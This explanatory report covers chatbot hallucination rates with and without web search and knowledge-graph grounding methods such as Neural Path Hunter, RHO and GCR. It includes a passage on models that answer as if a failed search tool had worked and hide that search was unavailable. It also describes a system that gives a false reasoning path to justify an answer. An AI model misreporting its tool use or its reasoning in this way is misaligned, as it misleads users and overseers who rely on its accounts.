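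OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes such a test, using prompts from two public benchmarks. LongFact asks for detailed answers about concepts or about specific objects such as people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. OpenAI's o3 model split each answer into separate claims and looked them up on the web. Claims that o3 judged false counted as hallucinations. The table shows the average hallucination rates from the card's charts, with browsing disabled and enabled, for OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking and for o3 itself.

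| Prompts | GPT-5-thinking, off | GPT-5-thinking, on | o3, off | o3, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Search reduced errors the most on the topics where the models made the most errors without it. In biographies, which are full of dates and places, it removed about three quarters of the false claims from both GPT-5-thinking and o3. On general concepts, it removed about a third of GPT-5-thinking's errors and a quarter of o3's. GPT-5-thinking without search also made fewer false claims than the older o3 with search, so better training can matter more than web access.

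Ordinary use produces more errors than these benchmarks. OpenAI also tested GPT-5-thinking, with search on, on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. According to *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of its claims were incorrect and 4.8% of its replies contained at least one major error. For o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. OpenAI had people check the automatic grader, and they agreed with it on 75% of claims. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. Even so, small differences between models are hard to trust at that level of agreement.

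Looking up text helps most with questions about events after a model's training. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared commercial chatbots with search on and off for 14 days, using questions about news from the United States and Canada. Accuracy was 89–97% with search and about 57% without it. Without search, Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 a day. This is close to the best case for search, because the questions were deliberately about new information that training could not have supplied.

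### A test that search does not solve

Short factual questions have become too easy to show what chatbots still get wrong. OpenAI reports that GPT-5-thinking, without the web, answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 40% wrongly. With search, it can reach 95.1% correct, according to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). About 3% of SimpleQA's own answers are probably wrong. *HalluHard* introduces a benchmark of the same name, with harder questions that require longer answers.

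It contains 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The chatbot must cite a source for every factual claim. In each domain except programming, the team drew 100 opening questions and checked up to five claims from each reply, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per model.

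A judge built on GPT-5-mini looks up each citation, opens the full text where it can, including PDFs, and checks whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check is a hallucination, and partial support counts as failure. One claim in the paper says that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the article that introduced SimpleQA, which is a real source but requires that the answers not change over time. For programming, the judge instead looks for packages and functions that don't exist and reports the share of replies that contain any.

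| Model | Search | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | off | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | on | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | off | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | on | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the end of 2025, and cut it by more than a quarter for OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking. The rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal questions and for Opus on programming, but by amounts small enough to be noise. On legal questions, GPT-5.2-thinking had a lower rate when it reasoned for longer without search (25.7%) than when it searched at its default reasoning effort (35.6%).

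For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately.

| Model | Search | Source missing or miscited | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | off | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | on | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | off | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | on | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search on, both models nearly always cite a real source. But more than half of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims still contain unsupported content, which accounts for almost all of its 52.6% hallucination rate on these questions. This may be partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they had found. A model could therefore cite a paper after reading only a summary and fill in the details from memory. Opus cited encyclopedic sources much more often, while GPT-5.2-thinking cited more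 research papers, so some of Opus's advantage may come from choosing sources that are easier to read rather than from reading them more carefully.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a much lower hallucination rate for GPT-5.2-thinking, below 1% with browsing on in each of five domains that include law and current news. The two results are compatible because OpenAI counts factual errors in answers to typical ChatGPT prompts, whereas HalluHard uses questions about obscure material and counts any claim that its citation doesn't fully support, even if the claim is true. People who ask ordinary questions should expect a rate closer to OpenAI's, but HalluHard's is more relevant to a lawyer or scientist who needs every detail to match its source.

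The HalluHard judge also makes mistakes. On a sample of about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was correct. On whether the source supported the claim, it agreed with them 87.9% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The judge reads at most about 1,500 words of evidence per claim, so it may miss support elsewhere in a long document. This probably inflates the hallucination rates somewhat, but it can't explain why they differ so much between models and between settings.

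The rate of invented facts rose as conversations got longer wherever the chatbot had to cite sources. A model's input includes its own earlier replies, and in the research conversations 4–20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again later. In programming conversations, the rate fell from turn to turn, probably because the user's requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

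### Where search adds little or nothing

Search doesn't help with every kind of question. *WildSEEK* (2026) tested GPT, Gemini and Claude models on factual and analytical queries and found no meaningful improvement in factuality when the models could search. In an experiment in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), models estimated quantities from datasets on subjects such as health and personality. Turning on search raised the median error by 140% for Claude Sonnet and by 77% for Gemini Pro. Only GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four models without search, improved, and its gain wasn't statistically significant. The paper's explanation is that search disrupts models that already know the subject well and helps those with gaps. The experiment used only 25 questions per dataset, so this is suggestive at best, but it fits OpenAI's finding that search helped most with the prompts where the models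 made the most errors.

Some models don't search when they should. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini often answered "not enough information" without calling the search tool that could have supplied the information, though this at least avoids a false statement. A small model is more likely to guess. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) examined 66 questions that a 1.7-billion-parameter model got wrong, although the larger model from which it had learned to search got them right. In 33 cases, the small model used a false memory or discounted what it had retrieved, and in 23 the search had not found enough information. Sixteen cases involved both problems.

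How much search helps also depends on how well the model writes queries. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) gave two small models the same search tool for French trivia questions. Accuracy rose from 47% to 79% for Qwen3.5-9B but only from 51% to 63% for Llama-3.1-8B, an older model with less training in using tools.

When a search tool fails, a model may answer as if it had worked. OpenAI tests for this by asking questions that require browsing while every call to the tool returns an error. In the GPT-5 system card, o3 gave a deceptive answer in 61% of these cases and GPT-5-thinking in 11%. GPT-5.2-thinking did so in 9.1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra, to disclose that search was unavailable.

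A system can be good at finding passages and still write poor replies. SemEval-2026 Task 8, a competition for systems that search documents during a conversation, scored these two abilities separately. The system in *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) came second of 38 teams at finding passages. At writing replies, it came 23rd of 26 in one track and 20th of 29 in another, mainly because its designers had not planned for questions that the documents couldn't answer.

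## How does Neural Path Hunter repair a reply with a knowledge graph?

A chatbot can have a good source in its input and still add a wrong name, as GPT-2 did in the exchange about Roald Dahl. Neural Path Hunter, which Dziri and colleagues published in 2021, corrects such names after the chatbot has written them, a strategy the team calls generate-then-refine. A critic looks for names in the draft that the knowledge graph doesn't support, and a second component replaces them with names from the graph. Because Neural Path Hunter only edits finished drafts, it can work with any chatbot without retraining.

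In an example released with Dziri and colleagues' code, a user asks about the book *Crescendo*, and the chatbot receives one fact, that Becca Fitzpatrick wrote it. The draft reply describes *Crescendo* as "a Romance novel by Becca Fitzpatrick". The author's name is correct, but the supplied fact doesn't include a genre, and a person answering the same question called the book young-adult fiction. Unless the wider graph lists *Crescendo* as a romance, a good repair would replace "Romance" and leave the rest unchanged.

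### Conversations that follow a path

To train and test the method, the team needed conversations that people had already linked to a graph. Moon, Shah and colleagues (2019) had collected 15,673 of them at Facebook, with 91,209 turns, for *OpenDialKG*. Their graph was a subset of Freebase, a public store of general facts, limited to the more prominent entities. It contained about 1.2 million triples, 100,813 entities and 1,358 kinds of relation.

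Each conversation had two online workers. The first received an entity, such as a film or an athlete, and opened a chat about it. The second saw a list of facts about that entity, each a path of one or two links, chose the one that seemed most natural and wrote a message around it. The list then changed to include paths from any entity the message had introduced, and the first worker continued from there. A conversation lasted about six messages. In conversations about films and books, the second worker played an assistant who makes recommendations, while in those about sport and music the two workers just chatted.

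For instance, when one speaker asks for a book by Mark Overstall, the reply follows the path "wrote", then "has genre", and arrives at "Romance". The whole conversation moves through the graph this way, and the dataset records each step. This record is more exact than Wizard of Wikipedia's because a path identifies both the entity the speaker moved to and the relation that led there.

Workers could also write a message without choosing a fact. Dziri and colleagues removed those turns, which left 29,222 of 77,430 (38%). Their results therefore cover only turns for which the graph contained a relevant fact.

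### What the graph has to support

Neural Path Hunter counts a claim as supported if it has a valid path in the k-hop subgraph around the context entity, which is whatever the conversation is about. Dziri's doctoral thesis, *Towards Building Coherent and Faithful Conversational Models* (2023), gives the example of a reply that says Jay Roach produced *Meet the Parents*. This counts as an intrinsic hallucination because the graph connects him to the film as its director.

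Roach was one of the producers of *Meet the Parents* as well as its director, so the reply would be true but unfaithful to the graph. The test will also count other true statements as hallucinations wherever the graph is incomplete.

### How the choice of words affects hallucination

Before building the repair system, the team studied how often a chatbot departs from the graph. They trained GPT-2 further on OpenDialKG, with the relevant triples in its input. They then had it write 1,500 replies, 300 with each of five decoding strategies, which are rules for picking the next word from the probabilities the model assigns.

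Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word. Beam search keeps several partial replies and ends with the one most probable overall. The other strategies pick each word at random from a shortlist, in proportion to its probability. Top-k sampling shortlists the k most probable words (k is 20 in this study). Nucleus sampling shortlists the smallest set of words whose probabilities reach a chosen total, here 0.5 or 0.9.

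Three annotators judged each reply against the conversation and the triples. Their agreement was good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A "generic" reply, such as "I don't know about that", makes no factual claim.

| Decoding | Extrinsic only | Intrinsic only | Both | All hallucinated | Faithful | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
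| Greedy | 17.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 21.3% | 69.0% | 9.7% |
| Beam search | 18.3% | 3.3% | 4.0% | 25.7% | 68.0% | 6.3% |
| Nucleus, 0.5 | 23.3% | 5.3% | 4.3% | 33.0% | 59.9% | 7.0% |
| Nucleus, 0.9 | 25.3% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 31.7% | 64.7% | 3.7% |
| Top-k, k = 20 | 28.3% | 7.0% | 5.0% | 40.3% | 55.0% | 4.7% |

Most errors were extrinsic under every strategy. GPT-2 mainly added names from outside the graph, as it did with the Wells novels, and less often mixed up the names it was given.

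Top-k sampling produced nearly twice as many hallucinated replies as greedy decoding (40.33% against 21.3%), a difference too large to be chance with 300 replies each. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the model often gives the highest probability to a correct word, but sampling picks a different one. Suppose that after "He also wrote" the model gives a 60% probability to the start of a title in the graph and spreads the other 40% over titles that aren't. Greedy decoding would always pick the supported title, while sampling from all of them would pick an unsupported one 40% of the time. This can't explain every error, since a fifth of the greedy replies were also hallucinated, and in those the most probable continuation was itself wrong.

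The team also concludes that more varied replies contain more hallucinations, but the table supports this only loosely. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word, gave the most generic replies and the fewest hallucinations. But nucleus sampling produced slightly fewer hallucinations at 0.9 than at 0.5, even though 0.9 allows more variety. That gap is small enough to be noise, so the safest conclusion is that greedy decoding produces more faithful replies than sampling.

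GPT-2 may have learned some of this behaviour from people. In OpenDialKG, 54.8% of the human replies name an entity that is in neither the conversation so far nor the 1-hop subgraph, and Wizard of Wikipedia has a similar problem with unsupported content. But the 54.8% probably overstates how often people strayed from their source, because the workers chose from paths of up to two links. A worker could have been shown a name two links away that is missing from the 1-hop subgraph.

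### Finding the unsupported names

The critic in Neural Path Hunter is a version of RoBERTa, a language model that reads a whole text at once. Given the conversation, the supplied triples and the draft, it labels every word of the draft as hallucinated or not. In the Dahl draft, it should mark *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man* and leave "Yes he did" unmarked.

No collection of replies with word-by-word labels existed, so the team made one by altering human replies from OpenDialKG. To imitate extrinsic hallucinations, they replaced a name in 60% of the altered examples with another of the same type, such as one person with another, making sure that the new name appeared in neither the subgraph nor the conversation. In the other 40%, they swapped subject and object to imitate intrinsic hallucinations. Because a program made the changes, it could also label the changed words, and no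 one had to do so by hand.

The swapped sentences are much cruder than most real mistakes. A reader can tell without a graph that a book didn't write a person, but has to look up whether Roach directed or produced a film. A critic can therefore do well on swapped sentences without learning to compare a claim with its source.

On 500 replies that people had annotated, a critic trained only on swaps had an F1 of only 37.7. (F1 combines the share of the critic's flags that are right with the share of hallucinations it catches.) Training only on replaced names gave 55.8, and training on both gave 70.4. The critic trained on both caught 61% of the hallucinations, and the next component cannot repair the 39% it missed.

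### From a blank to a query

After the critic flags the two Wells titles, the system hides them, leaving "He also wrote ___ and ___". It then uses two language models to work out what kind of entity belongs in each blank and which entity in the graph fits best.

The first is another RoBERTa, used as a masked language model, meaning one trained to fill in hidden words. It reads the conversation, the triples and the draft with its blanks, and produces a vector hᵢ for each blank. A masked model suits this task because it can use the words on both sides of a blank. In "___ wrote *The BFG*", the useful words come after the blank, so a model that reads only from left to right would miss them.

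The second is GPT-2, which goes through the blanks in order. For each one it receives the vector hᵢ together with eᵢ₋₁, the vector of the entity that the system chose for the previous blank:

qᵢ = LM(W [eᵢ₋₁ ; hᵢ])

The square brackets mean the system joins the two vectors end to end, and W is a table of learned numbers that shrinks the result back to the length of one vector. The output qᵢ is the query, which acts as the relation in a triple and stands for something like "is the author of, and fits this sentence". Including the previous entity matters when the reply lists several titles, because the second title should differ from the first.

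To compare the entities in the subgraph with the query, the system also needs a vector for each entity. The simpler option is to run each entity's name through GPT-2 and use the output vector. The alternative then passes these vectors through CompGCN, a network that adjusts each entity's vector according to its neighbours in the graph and the relations that link them.

### Choosing an entity

Each candidate o now forms a triple with the context entity c and the query q. The system scores the triple with DistMult, an existing formula that multiplies the three vectors number by number and adds up the products:

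s(c, q, o) = Σⱼ cⱼ qⱼ oⱼ

This example uses invented vectors of only two numbers. Roald Dahl is (2, 1), the query for the first blank is (1, 2), and *The BFG* is (1, 1), so *The BFG* scores 2 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 × 1 = 4. The next table adds two other candidates and a query of (3, −2) for the second blank.

| Candidate | Vector | Score, first blank | Score, second blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The BFG* | (1, 1) | 2 + 2 = 4 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
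| *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* | (1, 0.5) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Fantasy | (−1, 1) | −2 + 2 = 0 | −6 − 2 = −8 |

*The BFG* fills the first blank and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* the second, so the repaired reply says that Dahl also wrote those two books. The Wells novels can't be chosen, however plausible they sound, because they aren't among the candidates. Limiting the choice to the candidates is the main advantage over asking a language model to rewrite the sentence, since a rewrite could introduce another invented title.

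The restriction depends on a small subgraph. With k = 3, the links could run from Dahl to *Charlie*, then to its genre, then to fantasy books by any author. The candidates would include many titles that Dahl didn't write, and only the scores could keep them out of the reply.

DistMult also gives a fact the same score when its subject and object are swapped, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. The score alone therefore can't distinguish "Dahl wrote *The BFG*" from "*The BFG* wrote Dahl." Dziri and colleagues chose DistMult for its simplicity, and the sentence around the blank usually makes clear whether a person or a book belongs there.

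### Learning from wrong entities

To train the two models, the team hid all the names in human replies and had the system restore them. The training combines two errors:

L = L_MLE + λ L_NCE

L_MLE is the usual error for predicting the next word. L_NCE, the contrastive loss, compares the score of the right entity with the scores of wrong ones, which trains the model to produce queries that match the right one. The team tried values of λ between 0.1 and 1 and settled on 0.5.

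In Dziri, the formula for L_NCE has a minus sign before its second term, which must be a misprint. The correct form is

L_NCE = −log s(t) + log( s(t) + Σⱼ s(t′ⱼ) )

where t is the triple with the right entity, each t′ⱼ is a triple with a wrong one, and the scores have to be positive. The usual way to make them positive is to use the exponential of the DistMult score. The loss is then the negative logarithm of the right entity's share of the total. This agrees with *Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation* (2021), which describes the method as a softmax (scores turned into probabilities) over a sample of the possible answers.

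The sign determines whether training lowers or raises the wrong entities' scores. Suppose the right entity has a DistMult score of 4 and two wrong ones have 3 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 1, so the right entity has 72% of the total and the loss is 0.33. If training lowers the stronger wrong score from 3 to 1, the right entity's share rises to 94% and the loss falls to 0.07. With the minus sign, the same change would raise the loss from −8.33 to −8.07. Training minimizes the loss, so it would raise the wrong entities' scores instead.

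The choice of wrong entities also matters. The system can take them from the other examples it is processing at the same time, but for a question about Dahl these might be a footballer or a song, which are easy to reject. It can instead take 50 from the neighbourhood of the context entity, so the model has to learn finer distinctions, such as that a genre can't follow "He also wrote".

Dziri and colleagues tested these choices by hiding the names in human replies from the test set and checking how highly the retriever ranked the right ones. Retrieval was better when the wrong entities came from the neighbourhood than when they came from other examples. It got worse without the masked language model, and also without the contrastive loss, the only thing that trains the query to resemble the right entity. The plain GPT-2 vectors worked better than the CompGCN ones, which is surprising because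 CompGCN had learned from the structure of the graph. One possible reason is that the queries also come from GPT-2 and are easier to compare with vectors from the same model.

During this training, the system always receives the correct previous entity, but in use it receives the one it chose itself. A wrong choice can therefore make the next one more likely to be wrong.

### The gain on FeQA

The team repaired replies from three chatbots. GPT2-KG, the GPT-2 model from the human study, reads triples in its input. AdapterBot adds small trainable modules to an otherwise fixed dialogue model. GPT2-KE learns the graph's facts during training and has to recall them from its parameters. All three used greedy decoding.

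The main automatic measure was FeQA, which Durmus and colleagues designed in 2020 to check summaries. It hides a name or phrase in the reply and turns the sentence into a question that the hidden phrase answers. A question-answering model then answers the question using only the source, and FeQA measures how many words its answer shares with the hidden phrase. From "He also wrote *The Time Machine*", FeQA might generate "What did he also write?" If the model finds *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* in the source, the score is low because the titles don't match.

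FeQA can also make the opposite mistake and give a correct reply a low score. If the repaired reply names *The BFG* and the question-answering model finds *Charlie*, the titles again don't match, although the graph supports both. Conversations about books and films often include questions with several right answers, so a low score doesn't prove that a reply contains a hallucination.

| System | FeQA before repair | FeQA after repair | Gain in points | Relative gain |
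|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-KG | 26.54 | 28.98 | 2.44 | 9.2% |
| AdapterBot | 23.11 | 27.21 | 4.10 | 17.7% |
| GPT2-KE | 19.54 | 26.21 | 6.67 | 34.1% |

The abstract by Dziri and colleagues reports a 20.35% "relative improvement of faithfulness", which is the average of the last column, (9.19 + 17.74 + 34.14) / 3 ≈ 20.35. The average gain is 4.4 points on FeQA's scale of 0 to 100.

The gains behind the average also varied widely between systems. The repair helped GPT2-KE most, probably because its input contained no triples and the repair gave it access to the graph for the first time. GPT2-KG already had the relevant triples in its input and gained only 9%, which is a more relevant figure than the average for chatbots that already have a source.

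The critic also flagged fewer replies from each of the three systems after the repair. This is weaker evidence than the FeQA scores, because the same critic had selected which names to replace.

### What people found

For each chatbot, the team then had people judge 200 replies that the critic had flagged, before and after the repair, for a total of 1,200 judgments.

| System | Hallucinated before repair | Hallucinated after repair | Relative fall |
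|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-KG | 97.5% | 56.5% | 42.1% |
| AdapterBot | 95.5% | 59.0% | 38.2% |
| GPT2-KE | 97.0% | 58.5% | 39.7% |

The second headline figure, an improvement of 39.98% in human evaluation, is again an average of relative changes: (42.05 + 38.22 + 39.69) / 3 ≈ 39.98. The first column shows that almost everything the critic flagged really was a hallucination. The fall of around 40% in hallucination is strong evidence that the repair is useful, much stronger than the FeQA scores. The repair reduced fluency slightly, by about 4% for GPT2-KG.

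But more than half of the flagged replies still contained hallucinations after the repair. Although every replacement comes from the graph, a reply could remain unfaithful for several reasons. The critic may flag one wrong title and miss another. The retriever may pick an entity that is in the subgraph but doesn't fit the relation in the sentence, such as the name of a genre after "He also wrote". Or the error may be in the words around the name.

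These figures also leave out every hallucination that the critic didn't flag. Combining them with its recall gives a rough estimate of how much the whole system repairs:

0.61 × 0.40 ≈ 0.24

The critic detects about 61% of hallucinated replies, and the repair makes about 40% of those faithful, so together they correct roughly a quarter of all hallucinated replies. This estimate is approximate because the two percentages come from different samples, and the second is a net figure that also includes any correct replies the repair spoiled. If the estimate holds for GPT-2 with greedy decoding, the share of hallucinated replies would fall from about 21% to about 16%.

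For comparison, switching from top-k sampling to greedy decoding lowered the rate from 40% to 21% without a critic, graph search or extra training. Most of the improvement available to a 2021 chatbot of this kind came from changing this decoding setting. The repair still helps after that change, because greedy decoding picks the wrong word whenever the model's most probable word is wrong.

### What replacing names cannot fix

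Neural Path Hunter can change only the names in a reply. If a draft says that Dahl illustrated *The BFG*, the wrong word is "illustrated", which the system can't edit. It could make the sentence true by replacing Dahl with Quentin Blake, but then the reply would be about someone else. It also can't delete a claim or change the reply to "I don't know". The retriever returns the highest-scoring entity even when all the scores are poor, so a draft that lists three titles will get three names even if the graph doesn't contain three suitable ones.

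The method also assumes that someone has supplied the right part of the graph. In the experiments, the context entity came from the triples that the human speaker had chosen or from the conversation, which largely removed the hardest part of finding a source. A deployed chatbot would have to work out that "he" means Roald Dahl, or which of several works called *Crescendo* the user means. If it gets this wrong, the repair will replace correct names with names from the wrong subgraph. The released code also considers at most 100 neighbours of an entity by default, which could exclude the right answer for a prolific author. Later systems search the graph themselves, using large language models.

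Even with the right subgraph, a name the graph supports may be a poor reply. Moon and colleagues built OpenDialKG to study this problem. Their model predicts which entity a person would mention next, rather than writing sentences, and its first choice matched the person's only 13.2% of the time. The graph leads from *The Catcher in the Rye* to Nathaniel Hawthorne, a possible next topic in a conversation about novels, but also to the number 277. In another example, a speaker who likes David Guetta's songs asks the other for favourites. The person answered with the song "Club Can't Handle Me", while one of the simpler systems followed the relation "composer" and answered "David Guetta".

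## How is path grounding done with today's language models?

Neural Path Hunter, by Dziri and colleagues, uses the knowledge graph only after a chatbot has written a draft. Later systems also use it before or during writing, by adding graph data to the model's input, restricting the words the model can write, or letting the model query the graph several times before it answers. These methods can make invented paths rare or impossible. But a path can exist in the graph without answering the question, and a model can give a correct answer that didn't come from the path.

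Most of the evidence comes from question answering, where the reply is one name or a short list of names. Of the main systems, only RHO and Fine-Refine have results on conversations.

### Before writing: graph vectors in the input

Ji, Liu and colleagues, in *RHO (ρ)*, gave a dialogue model the graph in two forms. The 2023 system, built on BART, reads the relevant triples as text in front of the conversation. It also finds the words in the conversation that name an entity or relation, such as "X-Men 2", and adds two vectors to the model's usual vector for each of them:

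w̃ = w + w_local + w_global

Here w is the usual vector, w_local is the graph's own vector for that entity or relation, and w_global is an average over all the supplied triples, weighted toward those most relevant to the word.

The graph vectors come from TransE, which learns vectors so that subject plus relation is close to object. For example, if *X-Men 2* has the made-up vector (1, 2) and "directed by" has (2, −1), Bryan Singer's vector should be near (3, 1). Swapping subject and object breaks the sum, so TransE can tell which is the film and which is the director, unlike the DistMult formula in Neural Path Hunter. In the team's test of predicting missing entities in OpenDialKG's graph, TransE ranked the right one in its top ten 71% of the time, compared with 52% for DistMult.

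RHO then generates several candidate replies. A separate model estimates how likely each one is to lead back along the supplied path, and RHO keeps the candidate with the highest estimate. In the paper's example, a user asks about *X-Men 2*, and all three candidates correctly name Singer as the director. One adds that the film came out in 2003, which is true but isn't in the triples. Another adds nothing. The third also asks whether the user has seen *Superman Returns*, and RHO picks it because it uses both supplied triples. The reply that adds nothing is just as faithful, so the re-ranking favors replies that use more of the source, as well as replies that stay within it.

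Three people judged each of 100 replies per system. The comparison systems were Neural Path Hunter (NPH) applied to drafts from GPT-2 and from BART.

| System | Extrinsic only | Intrinsic only | Both | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with NPH | 18.0% | 8.7% | 0.7% | 72.7% |
| BART with NPH | 15.3% | 9.3% | 0.3% | 75.0% |
| RHO without re-ranking | 10.7% | 7.7% | 1.0% | 80.7% |
| RHO | 10.0% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 81.7% |

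RHO's headline 17.54% relative gain on the automatic FeQA score is over NPH on GPT-2, a different base model from RHO's. Over NPH on BART, the gain is 13%. In human ratings, the share of replies judged faithful rose from 75.0% to 81.7%. Ji and colleagues report that this increase is statistically significant, but it is based on only 100 replies per system. Re-ranking contributed one percentage point, probably because the model it uses is weak. That model's first choice of path matched the recorded one only 20% of the time.

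RHO can also produce a bad reply by copying the graph. In one conversation, a speaker is asked whether they would like more autobiographies besides *The Rise of Theodore Roosevelt*. The human replied that they would go with that book. RHO replied that the book "has genre Autobiography" and asked for other autobiographies. Its statement about the genre copies the triple exactly, but the wording is clumsy. The statement is also false, because Edmund Morris wrote the book, not Roosevelt.

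### During writing: blocking words that leave the graph

A model given triples in its input can still write a name or relation that isn't among them. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes GCR, a system that answers questions using Freebase and prevents this in one part of its output. Before it answers, GCR writes out a path through the graph, and it can write only paths that the graph contains.

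GCR collects every path of up to two links from the entity in the question and turns each one into a line of text. It stores the lines in a prefix tree, in which lines that begin with the same words share a branch until they differ. Suppose the graph has only three paths from Roald Dahl:

- Roald Dahl → wrote → *The BFG*
- Roald Dahl → wrote → *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*
- Roald Dahl → wrote → *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* → has genre → Fantasy

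A small language model, trained for this task, writes the path piece by piece. At each step, GCR multiplies the model's probability for the next piece by a factor C:

P(path | question) = Πᵢ P(wᵢ | question, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) × C(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

C is 1 if the text so far, including the new piece, matches the beginning of a stored path, and 0 if it doesn't.

Now suppose the question is which book Dahl wrote. After "Roald Dahl → wrote →", the model gives "The" a probability of 0.6 and "Charlie" 0.3. After "The", it gives "Time" 0.7 and "BFG" 0.2. After the full title of *Charlie*, it gives 0.8 to ending the path and 0.2 to continuing with the genre. (These numbers are invented, and every other step on these paths has a probability of 1.)

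| Continuation | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| *The Time Machine* | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0 |
| *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.24 |
| *The BFG* | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.12 |
| *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* → has genre → Fantasy | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.06 |

Without the tree, the model's most probable path leads to *The Time Machine*, a book by H. G. Wells. The tree still allows "The", because a stored title begins with that word, but it then sets the probability of "Time" to zero. GCR keeps the ten highest-scoring paths, so here it would keep all three valid ones.

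After each path, GCR turns off the constraint, and the small model writes a candidate answer. A larger general model, such as GPT-4o-mini, then reads the paths and candidates and writes the final answer, also without a constraint. The paper's claim of "zero reasoning hallucination" therefore applies only to the paths.

Luo and colleagues tested GCR on two sets of questions about Freebase, WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ). Most WebQSP questions need one or two links, while CWQ questions are longer and often add a condition. GCR's best versions gave at least one correct answer to 92.6% of WebQSP questions and 75.8% of CWQ questions, more than any of the 22 methods the researchers compared it with.

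### A real path can still be the wrong one

The tree guarantees that a path exists in the graph, but not that it answers the question. The path from Dahl to Fantasy is valid, but the user didn't ask for a genre. Such paths are common. When Luo and colleagues left out the general model and took the small model's answers directly, precision on CWQ (the share of answers that were correct) was 32.8%, although a valid path preceded every answer. With the general model, it was 61.1%.

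One of the paper's successes has this weakness. When asked who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is, GCR follows a path from Ferguson to his son Thomas, and from Thomas to his other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is right, but having a child together doesn't prove that two people are married. Ferguson also has children from an earlier marriage, and an equally valid path through one of them would lead to his former wife.

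The final answer also need not follow from the path. In Luo and colleagues' original tests of GCR on CWQ, all the paths behind correct answers were in Freebase when the tree constrained them. When the researchers removed the tree, only 48.1% of the paths behind correct answers were in Freebase, yet the system answered almost as many questions correctly. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models that use graphs, discusses this result.

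The most likely explanation is that the models could already answer many of the questions and produced plausible paths to go with the answers. For instance, when asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from, the unconstrained system produced a path that falsely said he was born in Tampa, then correctly answered Mobile, Alabama. A user who relied on that path to explain the answer would have been misled.

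However, the 48.1% figure covers only questions that the system answered correctly, and the other 51.9% of paths weren't necessarily false, since a path missing from Freebase may still be true. The result also doesn't hold for every dataset. On WebQSP, removing the tree lowered accuracy as well as conformance, so the constraint can help a model find the answer.

### Querying the graph in turns

GCR has to gather its paths before the model starts writing. An agent instead explores the graph in steps, using what it has retrieved to choose where to go next. In Think-on-Graph, the model receives the relations around an entity, selects which to follow, and then either continues or answers. Plan-on-Graph also splits the question into smaller goals and can go back when a path doesn't help answer the question.

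This flexibility is expensive. In *RouterKGQA*, Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that agents made 5.8 times as many calls to a language model as methods that retrieve paths in one go, and cost 26.7 times as much.

Agents can also discard correct answers during the search. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, give the example of a question asking which American directors have worked with winners of the Oscar for best actor. The graph lists 97 winners. An agent that keeps three entities at each step drops the other 94, along with every director who worked only with them. It may then judge the remaining directors' nationality from parametric memory and include Tom Hooper, who is British.

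Their own system, CCoR, chooses relations instead of individual entities. It follows "winner" and then "worked with" for all 97 actors at once, which gives a set of directors. A second query finds which of these directors the graph lists as American:

final answers = candidates ∩ candidates that meet the condition

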